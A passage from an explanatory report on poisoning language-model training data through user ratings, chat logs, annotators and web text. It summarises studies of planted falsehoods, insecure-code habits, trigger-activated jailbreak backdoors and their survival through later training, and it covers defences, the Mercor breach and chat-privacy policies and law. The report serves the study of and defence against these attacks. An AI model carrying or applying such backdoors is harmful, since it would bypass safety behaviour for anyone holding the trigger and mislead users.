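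| Web author | the full text of a page | whether the developer collects and keeps the page | often not |

A user can ask a model for an answer that contains a falsehood and then give it a thumbs-up, though users look the least able to poison a model because they can only rate what it has written.

### Planting facts through ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could change a model for everyone in this way. They simulated a user who gets a chatbot to produce either a true or a false statement and upvotes the false one. They mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones from a public feedback dataset, then used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the good and bad labels. Afterwards they asked the model about the same subjects without the manipulative instructions.

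| Planted content | Share choosing it in a two-option test | Effect on open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal | 5% before, 65% after | none at this dose |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | none at this dose |
| An insecure coding habit | 53% after | present in 60% of answers |

The two-option results are weaker than they look. A model that knew nothing about an animal would pick each option half the time, so a score of 65% is only moderately better than guessing. When Hillel and colleagues instead asked an open question about the animal or the news, the model still gave its original answer, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, 16% of answers contained false statements.

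The insecure code is more worrying. It doesn't check the identity of the website a program connects to, and the model wrote it in 60% of its solutions after the ordinary dose. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit a model already has is easier than introducing a new concept that contradicts its knowledge. Users of a poisoned model would also have trouble noticing the flaw, because the code works.

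The researchers also tested an attacker who could write the training examples directly, which users cannot do. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of the two-option tests and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Limiting users to rating the model's own words therefore gives real protection against planted facts, though much less against bad coding habits. When the model was trained with DPO instead of KTO, the effect was only about 11% on the two-option tests and 5% in open-ended answers.

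Hillel and colleagues did not train a frontier model. They found that GPT-5 produced a planted statement 43% of the time when a user steered it towards one, but they did not test whether the false rating would then affect OpenAI's training. Their experiments had no filters for suspicious prompts, no limits on accounts and no second reward signal.

Companies may also give ratings less influence than this experiment did. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which documents the development of a commercial chatbot, describes a failed attempt to train on predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where polite farewells are common, and seldom rewarded a useful clarifying question. The team went back to using the predictions only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers. The team did this to avoid bias, but it also gives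 fake ratings less influence, because the predictions are only one of several scores.

### A malicious annotator

An annotator who labels preference pairs can poison a model more directly. Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated such an annotator in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, using the safety part of Anthropic's 2022 collection, about 42,500 comparisons. The annotator adds a secret trigger to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. The goal is a model that behaves safely with everyone except people who know the trigger.

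The table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, meaning how often it scored the safer answer higher.

| Share of comparisons poisoned | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (about 212) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% (about 4,250) | 74.1% | 27.2% |

These labels do far more harm than the same number of random mistakes. If annotators flip 0.5% of all labels at random, the reward model hardly changes. The attacker flips labels only on prompts with the trigger, and flips all of them, so a preference held by a share $p$ of honest annotators appears there as $1-p$. The reward model chooses the safer answer 73% of the time without the trigger, so if it had learned this reversal perfectly, it would choose that answer about 27% of the time with the trigger. With 5% of the data poisoned, the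 rate had fallen almost that far. The model's accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so a standard test would not have revealed the attack.

Corrupting the reward model did not easily corrupt the assistant trained with it. In the last stage of training, the assistant writes answers and the reward model scores them, so the assistant must produce some harmful answers before training can reinforce them. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or more than 2,000, before the assistant responded to the trigger. An attack limited to one harmful topic worked with 3% of the comparisons poisoned.

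These figures come from Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They also depend on two assumptions that favor the attacker: nobody checks the labels, and the developer reuses the annotator's prompts, including those with the trigger, in the final stage of training. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker.

### Why a fixed number of documents matters

A larger training dataset does not necessarily make a model harder to poison. It would if an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that at least one kind of backdoor requires a roughly constant number of poisoned documents. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch,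 with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The planted behaviour was harmless but easy to measure, because the model produced gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At an average of 1,680 tokens each, the 250 documents totaled 420,000 tokens. The table compares that result with what an attacker would need if poisoned text had to make up 0.1% of the training data, the share an earlier study used. The last row is a hypothetical dataset far larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested.

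| Training text | Documents needed at 0.1% | 250 documents as a share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 15 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | about 8.9 million | 0.000003% |

One person can write 250 web pages, but few could place 8.9 million without anyone noticing. If the number stays fixed at larger scales, collecting more data no longer protects the developer. It may even help the attacker, because collecting from more places gives outsiders more opportunities to contribute.

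A likely reason is that clean text seldom contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to make the model unlearn its response. Souly and colleagues note that larger models also learn from fewer examples. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for ratings. In their test with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones still raised how often the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%.

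Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the stage closest to learning from chats. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples required changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, behaved similarly. But in these tests the attacker wrote the harmful answers in full, which a contractor who writes demonstrations could do but a chatbot user could not.

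Rando and Tramèr, by contrast, took their results as a sign that the percentage of poisoned data matters more than the count. When they poisoned 3% of the data and ran the final stage twice, the attack worked less well than with 5% and a single run, although the model had seen more poisoned prompts in total. This evidence is weak because seeing the same prompts twice teaches a model less than seeing new ones, and because the researchers never varied the amount of clean data. Reinforcement learning from a reward model may still follow a different rule from direct imitation.

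### Does a backdoor survive later training?

An assistant goes through several more rounds of training after pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive those rounds, and two papers from 2026 reach different conclusions on the question.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse produced models that complied with over 90% of harmful requests containing a trigger and almost none without it. A later round of DPO on clean preference pairs deactivated the backdoor.

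*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted a backdoor earlier in training and found it more durable. The models had 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and were being trained as agents that run commands on a computer. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then trained the models with clean demonstrations, DPO and reinforcement learning. One of their two backdoor designs survived all of this later training at both model sizes. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The backdoor rarely worked at that stage because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the finished product, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model would have missed it.

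The two results may differ because of what the clean training covered. In the first case, the clean pairs taught the model to avoid harmful answers, which is the behaviour the backdoor had reversed. Ordinary training for a computer agent may never cover the planted behaviour. Neither result shows that the effect of a few hundred poisoned documents can survive a full training process, because a poisoned share of 0.1% is about 600 times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model.

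### From web pages to chat logs

Most of the alarming results about small numbers of poisoned samples concern pretraining, where the attacker writes the text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how outsiders could get such text into pretraining data by adding it to ordinary websites. It follows the text through the extraction and quality filters that decide what enters a training set, and finds that natural-looking passages without chat formatting can still affect a model.

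Chat logs are harder to poison because the model writes the answers and developers usually keep only a small part of the log. If a company trains on a random 1% of its rated conversations, an attacker who wants 100 poisoned examples in the training set has to submit about 10,000. The fixed number of poisoned examples an attack needs includes only those that reach training, so random sampling makes the attacker's work grow with the size of the log again. InstructGPT's 200-prompt limit per user and the selection behind WildFeedback, which kept about 3% of WildChat, both reduced what any one person could contribute.

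This protection weakens when the selection is not random. Developers look for conversations with clear feedback, which an attacker can supply. A planted statement also has to get past the model that sorts the log. UNO, for example, uses feedback that conflicts with the model's own assessment to train a separate critic instead of the main model, which should keep most invented facts out of the main model. But feedback that encourages something the model already tends to do, such as writing insecure code, would pass because it looks familiar.

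Some interaction logs also contain much more of the user's own text. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens recording how developers work with code. A programmer who writes a file controls every word of it, so such a log resembles a web page more than a thumbs-up rating. None of the experiments described here tested this kind of log.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to limit how much each account can contribute. If an attack needs $n$ poisoned examples in training, each account may submit $c$, and the developer uses a random share $s$ of the log, the attacker needs about

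$$\frac{n}{c \times s}$$

accounts. The table assumes that 100 examples are enough, as in the test with false financial news.

| Examples allowed per account | Accounts needed if all logs are used | Accounts needed if 1% are used |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 5 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

The cap has to apply before sampling, or one busy account can submit thousands of examples and fill its quota. A cap may reduce quality only slightly, since Peng and colleagues found that reward models improved when the same amount of data came from more people. But it discards long histories from heavy users, which a developer needs to learn individual preferences. It also works only if accounts are hard to obtain. A free service that requires no login, like the one behind WildChat, cannot reliably count people. Charging for accounts or checking phone numbers would help, but it also keeps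 out honest users.

Deduplication removes copies of the same message, so it stops an attacker who sends identical copies but not one who has a language model reword each copy. Hillel and colleagues found that varied wording did not weaken their attack. Deduplication also removes popular templates that real people use.

Anomaly detection examines how sources behave instead of the wording of their feedback. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends recording how fast each source submits feedback and comparing the mix of ratings with the usual mix. Its example is a 400% rise in five-star ratings for one tool from a single region or range of internet addresses. Feedback that arrives in bursts or at perfectly regular intervals may come from a script.

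Even a good detector will flag mostly honest users when attackers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million raters are attackers, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 900 attackers and about 100,000 honest users, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts are hostile. Banning all of these accounts would be unfair, but leaving their ratings out of training removes only about 0.1% of the data. The loss is more serious if it falls on one group, such as speakers of a small language who all live in one region and respond to the same news. An attacker who rates at a human pace from many places will look normal to the detector.

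Holding new data back for a few weeks gives the developer time to find coordinated accounts before their ratings affect anyone. The delay works poorly for live training like Cursor's, which depends on fresh reactions. A developer could compromise by letting new feedback change a small experimental version first.

Training methods can offer some protection too. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO meant to withstand a limited number of malicious label flips. The developer has to guess that number in advance. If the guess is too low, the attack may succeed, and if it is too high, the model may learn less from honest labels.

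Testing before release works well against degraded safety, since the developer already has prompts that a safe model should refuse. Planted facts are harder to find because nobody can test every claim, though a developer can concentrate on subjects that appear in an unusual number of new ratings. Backdoors are the hardest to detect, because in all four backdoor studies described above, the poisoned models looked almost normal without the trigger. Besides testing, Banerjee and Aarne recommend examining the model's internal workings and monitoring it after release, but they consider all the available defences underdeveloped.

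Training on user logs first and finishing with data from trusted annotators may also help. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened some of their backdoors, and clean DPO switched off the one in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. But this last stage may also erase some of what users had legitimately taught the model and, as the computer agents show, may not remove a backdoor outside the subjects it covers.

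### Is the paid channel safer?

A vendor usually knows who its annotators are and can test and dismiss them. If it discovers that an annotator has carried out an attack, it can remove everything that person produced. But a chatbot company may never find out which accounts belong to the same attacker.

But each annotator also supplies a larger share of a smaller dataset. If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had divided the ranking work equally, each would have ranked answers to about 825 prompts, or 2.5% of the total. That is five times the share that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward models, and two contractors working together would have reached the 5% needed to affect the assistant. In a project with 10,000 contractors, an equal share is only 0.01%, and reaching 5% would take 500 people. Expert data is closer to the first case, because a few specialists may produce all of a developer's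 data on a narrow subject.

Gold questions, the hidden test items with known answers, would not expose this kind of attacker. The annotator can label every gold question honestly and cheat only on prompts that contain the trigger. Comparing annotators with one another works better. Rando and Tramèr point out that a developer could have one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, whereas in Anthropic's 2022 collection the same person did both. If 5% of annotators were malicious, the developer assigned work at random and every honest annotator labelled correctly, a majority vote of three would reduce the corrupted labels from 5% to

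$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

The developer has to pay for the extra labels. The remaining 0.7% is still above the share that damaged the reward models, though well below the share needed to affect the final assistant. Real annotators also make honest mistakes, which would sometimes put the attacker in the majority.

Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but few researchers have studied how feasible this is. Paying and identifying these contractors makes an attack riskier for the attacker but does not rule it out.

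### The Mercor breach

Attackers can also target the company that stores annotators' work. In March 2026, hackers broke into Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for leading AI companies. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of firms affected by an attack on LiteLLM, free software that connects applications to AI services (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*; Smalley, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). A group known as TeamPCP had hidden code in LiteLLM that stole passwords and access keys. The infected versions were available for roughly 40 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

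Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web, citing court filings and the hackers' claims, reports that this included source code, a user database, recorded interviews and identity documents. A lawsuit alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but kept working with the company. Their concern was partly commercial, because a vendor's files may reveal how a client selects examples and instructs its annotators.

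Mercor later gave a much milder account. In June, Mercor (2026) said that the breach had affected sensitive information about only a very limited subset of its nearly five million experts. It said that customers had lost little because many of them run the work on their own platforms, and that all frontier labs had since increased their work with the company. However, Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor lost its work with Meta because of the breach. Both could be true if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

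All of this concerns theft, and neither Mercor nor the news reports describe anyone changing a label, a rubric or a demonstration. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that hackers reached datasets and other AI-related material in two October 2026 breaches at Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, but does not mention altered data either.

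Theft can still help an attacker poison a model. Some stolen keys let their holder change files as well as read them. An intruder who could edit a finished set of preference pairs could carry out the attack studied in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), which flips existing labels without adding examples. According to the paper, the effect of such flips on the trained model is indirect and hard to predict. Stolen instructions could also help someone write poisoned material that passes review. In a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, spies inside a company's network work out how its data filters operate, then flood public code repositories with text that gets past them.

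Developers can guard against altered files fairly easily by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of each batch when the annotators finish it and checking it again before training. Any later change to the file would produce a different fingerprint. The record has to be stored where an intruder cannot reach it, and the check does not catch labels that were already bad when the annotator wrote them.

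### Has anyone done it?

As of December 2026, no developer has publicly confirmed that attackers poisoned a frontier model through chat logs or user ratings. In the closest reported case, which involved public code, Banerjee and Aarne write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. They write that this text, placed in 2025, later let users bypass the model's safety rules. The researcher worked alone, which makes poisoned pretraining data a practical threat.

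There is no confirmed case of poisoning through chat logs, but this is only modest evidence that the route is safe. Companies publish little about how they use ratings or what attacks they find in them, and a good backdoor would leave no sign until somebody used it. If an attacker did train a model to write insecure code, the habit would be hard to trace to the attack even after someone discovered it, since models also write insecure code on their own.

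## How do AI companies use customers' chats, and what limits them?

An AI company stores far more conversations than it is allowed to train on. Company policy, users' settings and privacy law exclude some conversations before any filtering for quality or poisoning, and they exclude some kinds more than others.

### Default settings

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the privacy policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They coded each company's documents using a scheme they based mainly on California's consumer privacy law. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, though the researchers could not be certain because the policies often left out essential information. Some companies kept the data indefinitely, and it could include uploaded files and sensitive health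 or biometric information.

The table gives the consumer terms of three of these companies, taken from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (last revised October 2026).

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company may train on chats | by default on Free, Plus and Pro plans | if the user's training setting allows it | while "Keep activity" is on |
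| How to refuse | turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | change the choice in Privacy Settings | turn off "Keep activity" |
| Storage with training on | until the user deletes the chat | five years | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that reviewers have read |
| Storage with training off | until the user deletes the chat | 30 days | 72 hours |

Opt-out settings have exceptions. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. When a user gives Google feedback, Google also collects up to 24 hours of their earlier chats. A user who rates advice about bleach could therefore, without thinking about it, also share a message about a dispute with their landlord from earlier in the same conversation.

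Two other exceptions concern safety. Anthropic may train its safety systems on conversations it has flagged for review, regardless of the user's training setting, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, even when the main training setting is off. Separately, Google tells users that their settings do not stop it from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

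An opt-out also applies only to future chats. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises only that new conversations will stay out of training. Users of ChatGPT or Gemini can ask a single sensitive question in a temporary chat, which OpenAI and Google do not use for training.

Business customers get the opposite default. OpenAI does not train on data from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces or its API, the interface programmers use, unless the organisation agrees to share it. By default, Anthropic also excludes data from its work, government and education plans and its API. Four years ago, API customers wrote most of the prompts for InstructGPT, but OpenAI now has to invite them to contribute their data.

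### Anthropic's change of terms

Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users had turned the option on. In August of that year it switched to an opt-out model, as Wheeler (2025) recorded in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms. Anthropic presented the change as a choice. New users would pick a setting when they signed up, and existing users could pick one in a pop-up window until 8 October, after which they had to decide before they could keep using Claude. It is fair to call this a choice, since everyone had to answer, and also fair to call it opt-out, since the new terms allow training unless the user disables it.

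Anthropic's new terms covered only new chats and old ones that users resumed. They also extended the storage period from 30 days to five years for users who allow training. If a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic will not use it in future training.

Later revisions have not changed users' choice about training. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists a January 2026 notice on health data and, from July, new details about the data Claude exchanges with other companies' apps when it carries out tasks. The July change matters for training because an agent's log can contain the emails and calendars of other people who never saw the pop-up window.

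### Project Lily

OpenAI still pays people to judge answers to users' requests, as it did for InstructGPT. It is hiring hundreds of contractors for a programme called Project Lily. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes the work, drawing on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels, users' prompts and the rating system. A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. The contractor then summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and criticises several answers from ChatGPT.

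The summary is a sensible addition because contractors have to guess what the user meant, and a ranking alone does not record that guess. With the summaries, OpenAI can see whether two contractors disagreed about the answers or understood the request differently.

Contractors sometimes see a "user memories summary" above a prompt, which describes what the person has used ChatGPT for and may include where they live. The HealthBench physicians disagreed more often when a prompt lacked context, so this summary probably makes the ratings more reliable. If it mentioned wool carpets, the contractor would know to mark down the advice about bleach. But it would also tell a stranger about the user's home, and any detail that helps a contractor understand a request may also help identify the person who made it.

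Under the guides, contractors should discourage flattery and stop ChatGPT from presenting itself as a person. ChatGPT may say that it found information, but should not claim to have a chef's tastes, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which relays 404 Media's findings. Contractors also look for condescension, emojis and "AI-speak".

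They do not grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, although one guide lists accuracy as one quality of an excellent response. Tech Times UK infers that other teams check the facts.

The work reportedly pays more than $50 an hour, but one reviewer called it "very rote" and complained that the rules kept changing and often contradicted each other. When the rules change, ratings made months apart may reflect different standards, and a model trained on both sets will learn a mixture.

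Contractors will never see most conversations. If 500 contractors each read 40 conversations a day, 250 days a year, they would read five million annually, while ChatGPT's users send 2.5 billion messages a day. Five million is still many private conversations, and some of the prompts Cox saw asked ChatGPT not to share their contents. A person who works with the prompts doubted that users imagine a contractor reading them.

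### What the companies said

OpenAI told Cox that it removes personal information before contractors see a prompt, but acknowledged that some sensitive details get through. Contractors do not see usernames, and under the guides they must escalate any task that contains personal information. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that when 404 Media asked where OpenAI had told users about human readers, the company answered only after publication, by pointing to a help page.

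As of December 2026, OpenAI states on a help page that authorised staff and outside service providers may read content to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. It also says there that it sends selected content to providers for annotation. Users could find this out, but few people read a help page before asking a chatbot an everyday question.

Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that people also review Claude conversations if the user has the training setting on, and said it removes account identifiers first. Google is more open about human review. In its privacy notice, it warns users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. It says reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. In effect, these reviewers write demonstrations for real users' prompts, which Google says it uses to improve its models.

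Meta's contractors seem to have seen more personal data than OpenAI's. Four people who reviewed Meta AI chats through outside training companies said they repeatedly came across personal data, including phone numbers and email addresses, and two had seen users' selfies (Shibu, 2025, *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*). Fortune (2025) notes that human review is common in the industry and that Facebook was paying contractors to transcribe users' audio chats as early as 2019.

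### How a private detail gets into a model

A chatbot can repeat a detail from a chat to a stranger only if the company's redaction misses the detail and the model then memorises it.

OpenAI redacts prompts for Project Lily with a version of Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information. OpenAI says the model can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references, and that it can remove too much or too little when context is limited, especially in short texts.

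Long conversations are risky for another reason, which is that they contain more details to miss. If a filter misses each identifying detail with probability $m$, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ details survives is

$$1 - (1-m)^n$$

If a filter missed a hypothetical 2% of personal details, each independently, it would leave at least one unredacted in 2% of conversations with one detail, 18% of those with ten, and 64% of those with fifty. Real misses are not independent, since a filter that fails to recognise a rare name will probably fail every time the name appears. A combination of details, such as a job, an illness and a small town, can also identify a person without a name.

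Stricter redaction makes chats harder to evaluate. If the filter deletes the name of a cleaning product because it looks like a surname, the contractor reviewing the chat can no longer tell whether the product is safe for wool.

People see the remaining chats before a model is trained on them. A contractor who secretly pastes a prompt into another chatbot shares it with a second company, and thieves can steal copies from a vendor, as they did from Mercor.

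Memorisation is a by-product of ordinary training, which makes a model more likely to produce the exact words of its training examples. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some appeared in only one training document. Later work by Carlini and others found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise passages that are repeated more often in the training data.

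GPT-2 was trained on public web pages, so researchers could check its output against the originals. Outsiders can't check a commercial model against a company's private chats, so it is much harder for them to measure how much of its users' conversations the model has memorized. Repetition is some reason for concern, because a person who uses a chatbot for all their correspondence may paste the same signature and address into hundreds of chats. Removing duplicate conversations would leave these details in, because the rest of each message differs.

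The privacy risk also depends on the training method. Imitation training, as used for Vicuna, teaches a model to produce only the replies, but replies often repeat what the user wrote. A chatbot that drafts a tenant's letter to a landlord will include the tenant's name and address, and the model then learns to produce them. Contractors' ratings carry less risk when they train only a reward model, because the assistant does not learn to imitate the rated text.

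### Why deletion is difficult

Separating chats from accounts protects users' privacy when reviewers read their chats, but it also makes the chats harder to delete because the company can no longer easily find a particular person's chats. OpenAI erases a deleted chat within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account. Google keeps a chat that reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes it, because the reviewed copy is no longer connected to the account.

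Removing a conversation from a dataset does not change a model that has already learned from it. The sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it. Anthropic says that models do not store text like a database, and that it has only a limited ability to find training data about a particular person. It invites people who see their personal data in Claude's answers to report it, with the prompt and a screenshot. This process addresses the model's answers rather than what it has learned, and helps only people who notice the problem.

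The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's national data protection authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, even though it contains no database. Whether it counts as anonymous depends partly on how likely it is that someone could extract the data, so memorisation matters legally as well as technically.

### What European law requires

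The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a company handles personal data about people in the European Union. The company needs a reason that the law recognises, called a legal basis. It must also tell people what it is doing with their data and, in many cases, let them object.

Google explains its legal bases for using chats in unusual detail. It relies on its contract with the user to answer questions, on "legitimate interests" to improve its models with chats, and on consent to train on audio and Gemini Live recordings. A company relying on legitimate interests doesn't have to ask users first, as it would for consent, but it must need the data for a genuine purpose, weigh that purpose against people's rights, and let users object. The legal basis therefore largely determines whether a company gets data from everyone who ignores the settings or only from people who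 agree.

A company can describe its legitimate interests broadly. Wheeler notes that one of Anthropic's is to ensure that AI has a positive impact on society. That goal does not show that training on a particular conversation is necessary to reach it. Legitimate interests are also not enough for health data and other sensitive categories, which need a further justification such as explicit consent. People often ask chatbots about their symptoms, so a company that relies on legitimate interests has to filter out such chats or find another ground for using them.

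The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025 that an organisation collecting personal data must tell people at the time who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify them. Constantin applies the ruling to Project Lily and argues that OpenAI had to tell users about the contractors when it collected the conversations, even if no contractor could work out who had written them. The case concerned an EU agency that had passed comments to a consultant, so this is an inference from the ruling, not a finding against OpenAI. It is still a strong argument against treating the removal of usernames as a substitute for notice.

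Italy's regulator had already fined OpenAI €15 million, including €9 million for processing data without an adequate legal basis, and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The decision shows how one regulator interprets the law, but OpenAI said it would appeal, and the courts may interpret it differently.

### American lawsuits and a bankruptcy

In the United States, disputes over chat data depend more on state privacy laws and on whether a company misled its customers. Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI had misled them about privacy while "strangers" at other companies reviewed millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* describes another proposed class action, filed in October,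 which alleges that OpenAI trained on data from millions of young users without valid consent. The plaintiffs in both cases will have to prove their allegations. The second case could matter more for training data, because a company that lost such a lawsuit might have to identify which conversations came from children.

Courts can also make a company keep data that users want deleted. In May 2025 a federal court hearing the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September.

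A company may also fail before its promises about users' data expire, so someone who agreed to let it keep their chats for years may find that another company ends up holding them. Character.AI, whose chatbots play companions and fictional characters, went bankrupt in October 2026, and 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats, as TechSpot reported in November. When the company announced a buyer in December, subject to court approval, it said that user data would move with the service but that the accounts and data of under-18s would not.

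### Whose conversations are missing?

Privacy rules also change what a model can learn, because people often do skilled work in business accounts. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 conversations involve skilled professional work, 140 of them in business accounts, and that the other 800 all come from consumers. Excluding business accounts leaves 60 skilled conversations out of 860, so their share falls from 20% to 7%. If 40% of the remaining professionals opt out, compared with 20% of everyone else, the share falls to about 5%.

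These numbers are invented, and the real loss varies by subject. Programmers who use Claude Code or Codex through personal accounts still contribute their sessions as training data unless they opt out. A hospital or law firm that keeps its staff on a business plan contributes nothing by default. OpenAI's exception for Daybreak lets it recover some expert work in cybersecurity, which it has a particular reason to want.

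Opt-outs affect ratings less than transcripts. At OpenAI, people who have opted out still contribute any conversation they rate. If they rate conversations as often as other ChatGPT consumers, their share of the rated conversations will match their share of consumers, but the unrated conversations will exclude them. However, people who have opted out may be less willing to rate a conversation, especially if they know that doing so lets OpenAI use it.

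The loss also varies within one person's conversations. Someone who generally allows training may open a temporary chat to ask about a divorce or a lump, so the company can train on that user's recipe requests but not on the questions where bad advice does the most harm. OpenAI and Google advise users not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Users who follow this advice will leave out details or ask vaguer questions. "How do I clean a rug?" reveals less than a message about what was spilled, where and by whom, but it also gives the model less information to answer with and the reviewer less to judge.

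It is hard for outsiders to establish how much people change what they write when they know others may read it. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Stanford researcher Anka Reuel points out that no independent source can corroborate the usage figures that companies publish. The short conversations in WildChat are only a hint of the effect, because its users differed from ordinary ChatGPT users in other ways besides knowing that strangers would read their chats. A company could measure the effect more reliably by showing a random half of its new users a more prominent notice about human review, then comparing what the two halves ask.

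If a prominent notice about how chats are used did make people more guarded, the company would have an incentive to make the notice inconspicuous, which European law is meant to prevent. The company could instead hire specialists to recreate the conversations missing from its logs, or buy records of real work from the businesses that hold them.

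## What does a usable training example cost from each source?

The market in which developers buy specialists' work has changed quickly. For two decades, the best-known source of cheap labels was Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where companies paid people a few cents per task to tag photos, transcribe speech or answer surveys. At its peak, more than 500,000 workers reportedly used it. In August 2026, Amazon announced that it would shut the site down on 30 September, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*. By then, models could do many of these tasks, and some workers were already using them. In 2023, researchers in Switzerland estimated that as many as 46% of workers used AI for their tasks.

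Buyers now want work that models cannot yet do reliably. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) describes how the vendor Mercor produces it. For one project, Mercor advertised for lawyers with native Mandarin and at least two years of practice in China. It offered $70 to $80 an hour for at least 20 hours a week over about two months. Applicants had two interviews with an AI system and then did a paid trial. On some Mercor projects, a writer creates each task, which is usually a prompt with a rubric and sometimes files. A reviewer then approves it, sends it back or discards it.

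Some tasks now include a simulated workplace. Engineers based the tasks in APEX-SWE, a test of software skills that Mercor built with the coding company Cognition, on real faults in public projects. For each task, an engineer wrote 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system messages and hid 10 to 20 lines showing symptoms of the fault among them. The engineer also set up chat records, monitoring tools, a working copy of the software and a reference repair. An agent has to find and fix the fault, and automatic tests or a rubric determine whether it succeeded.

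### What the work pays

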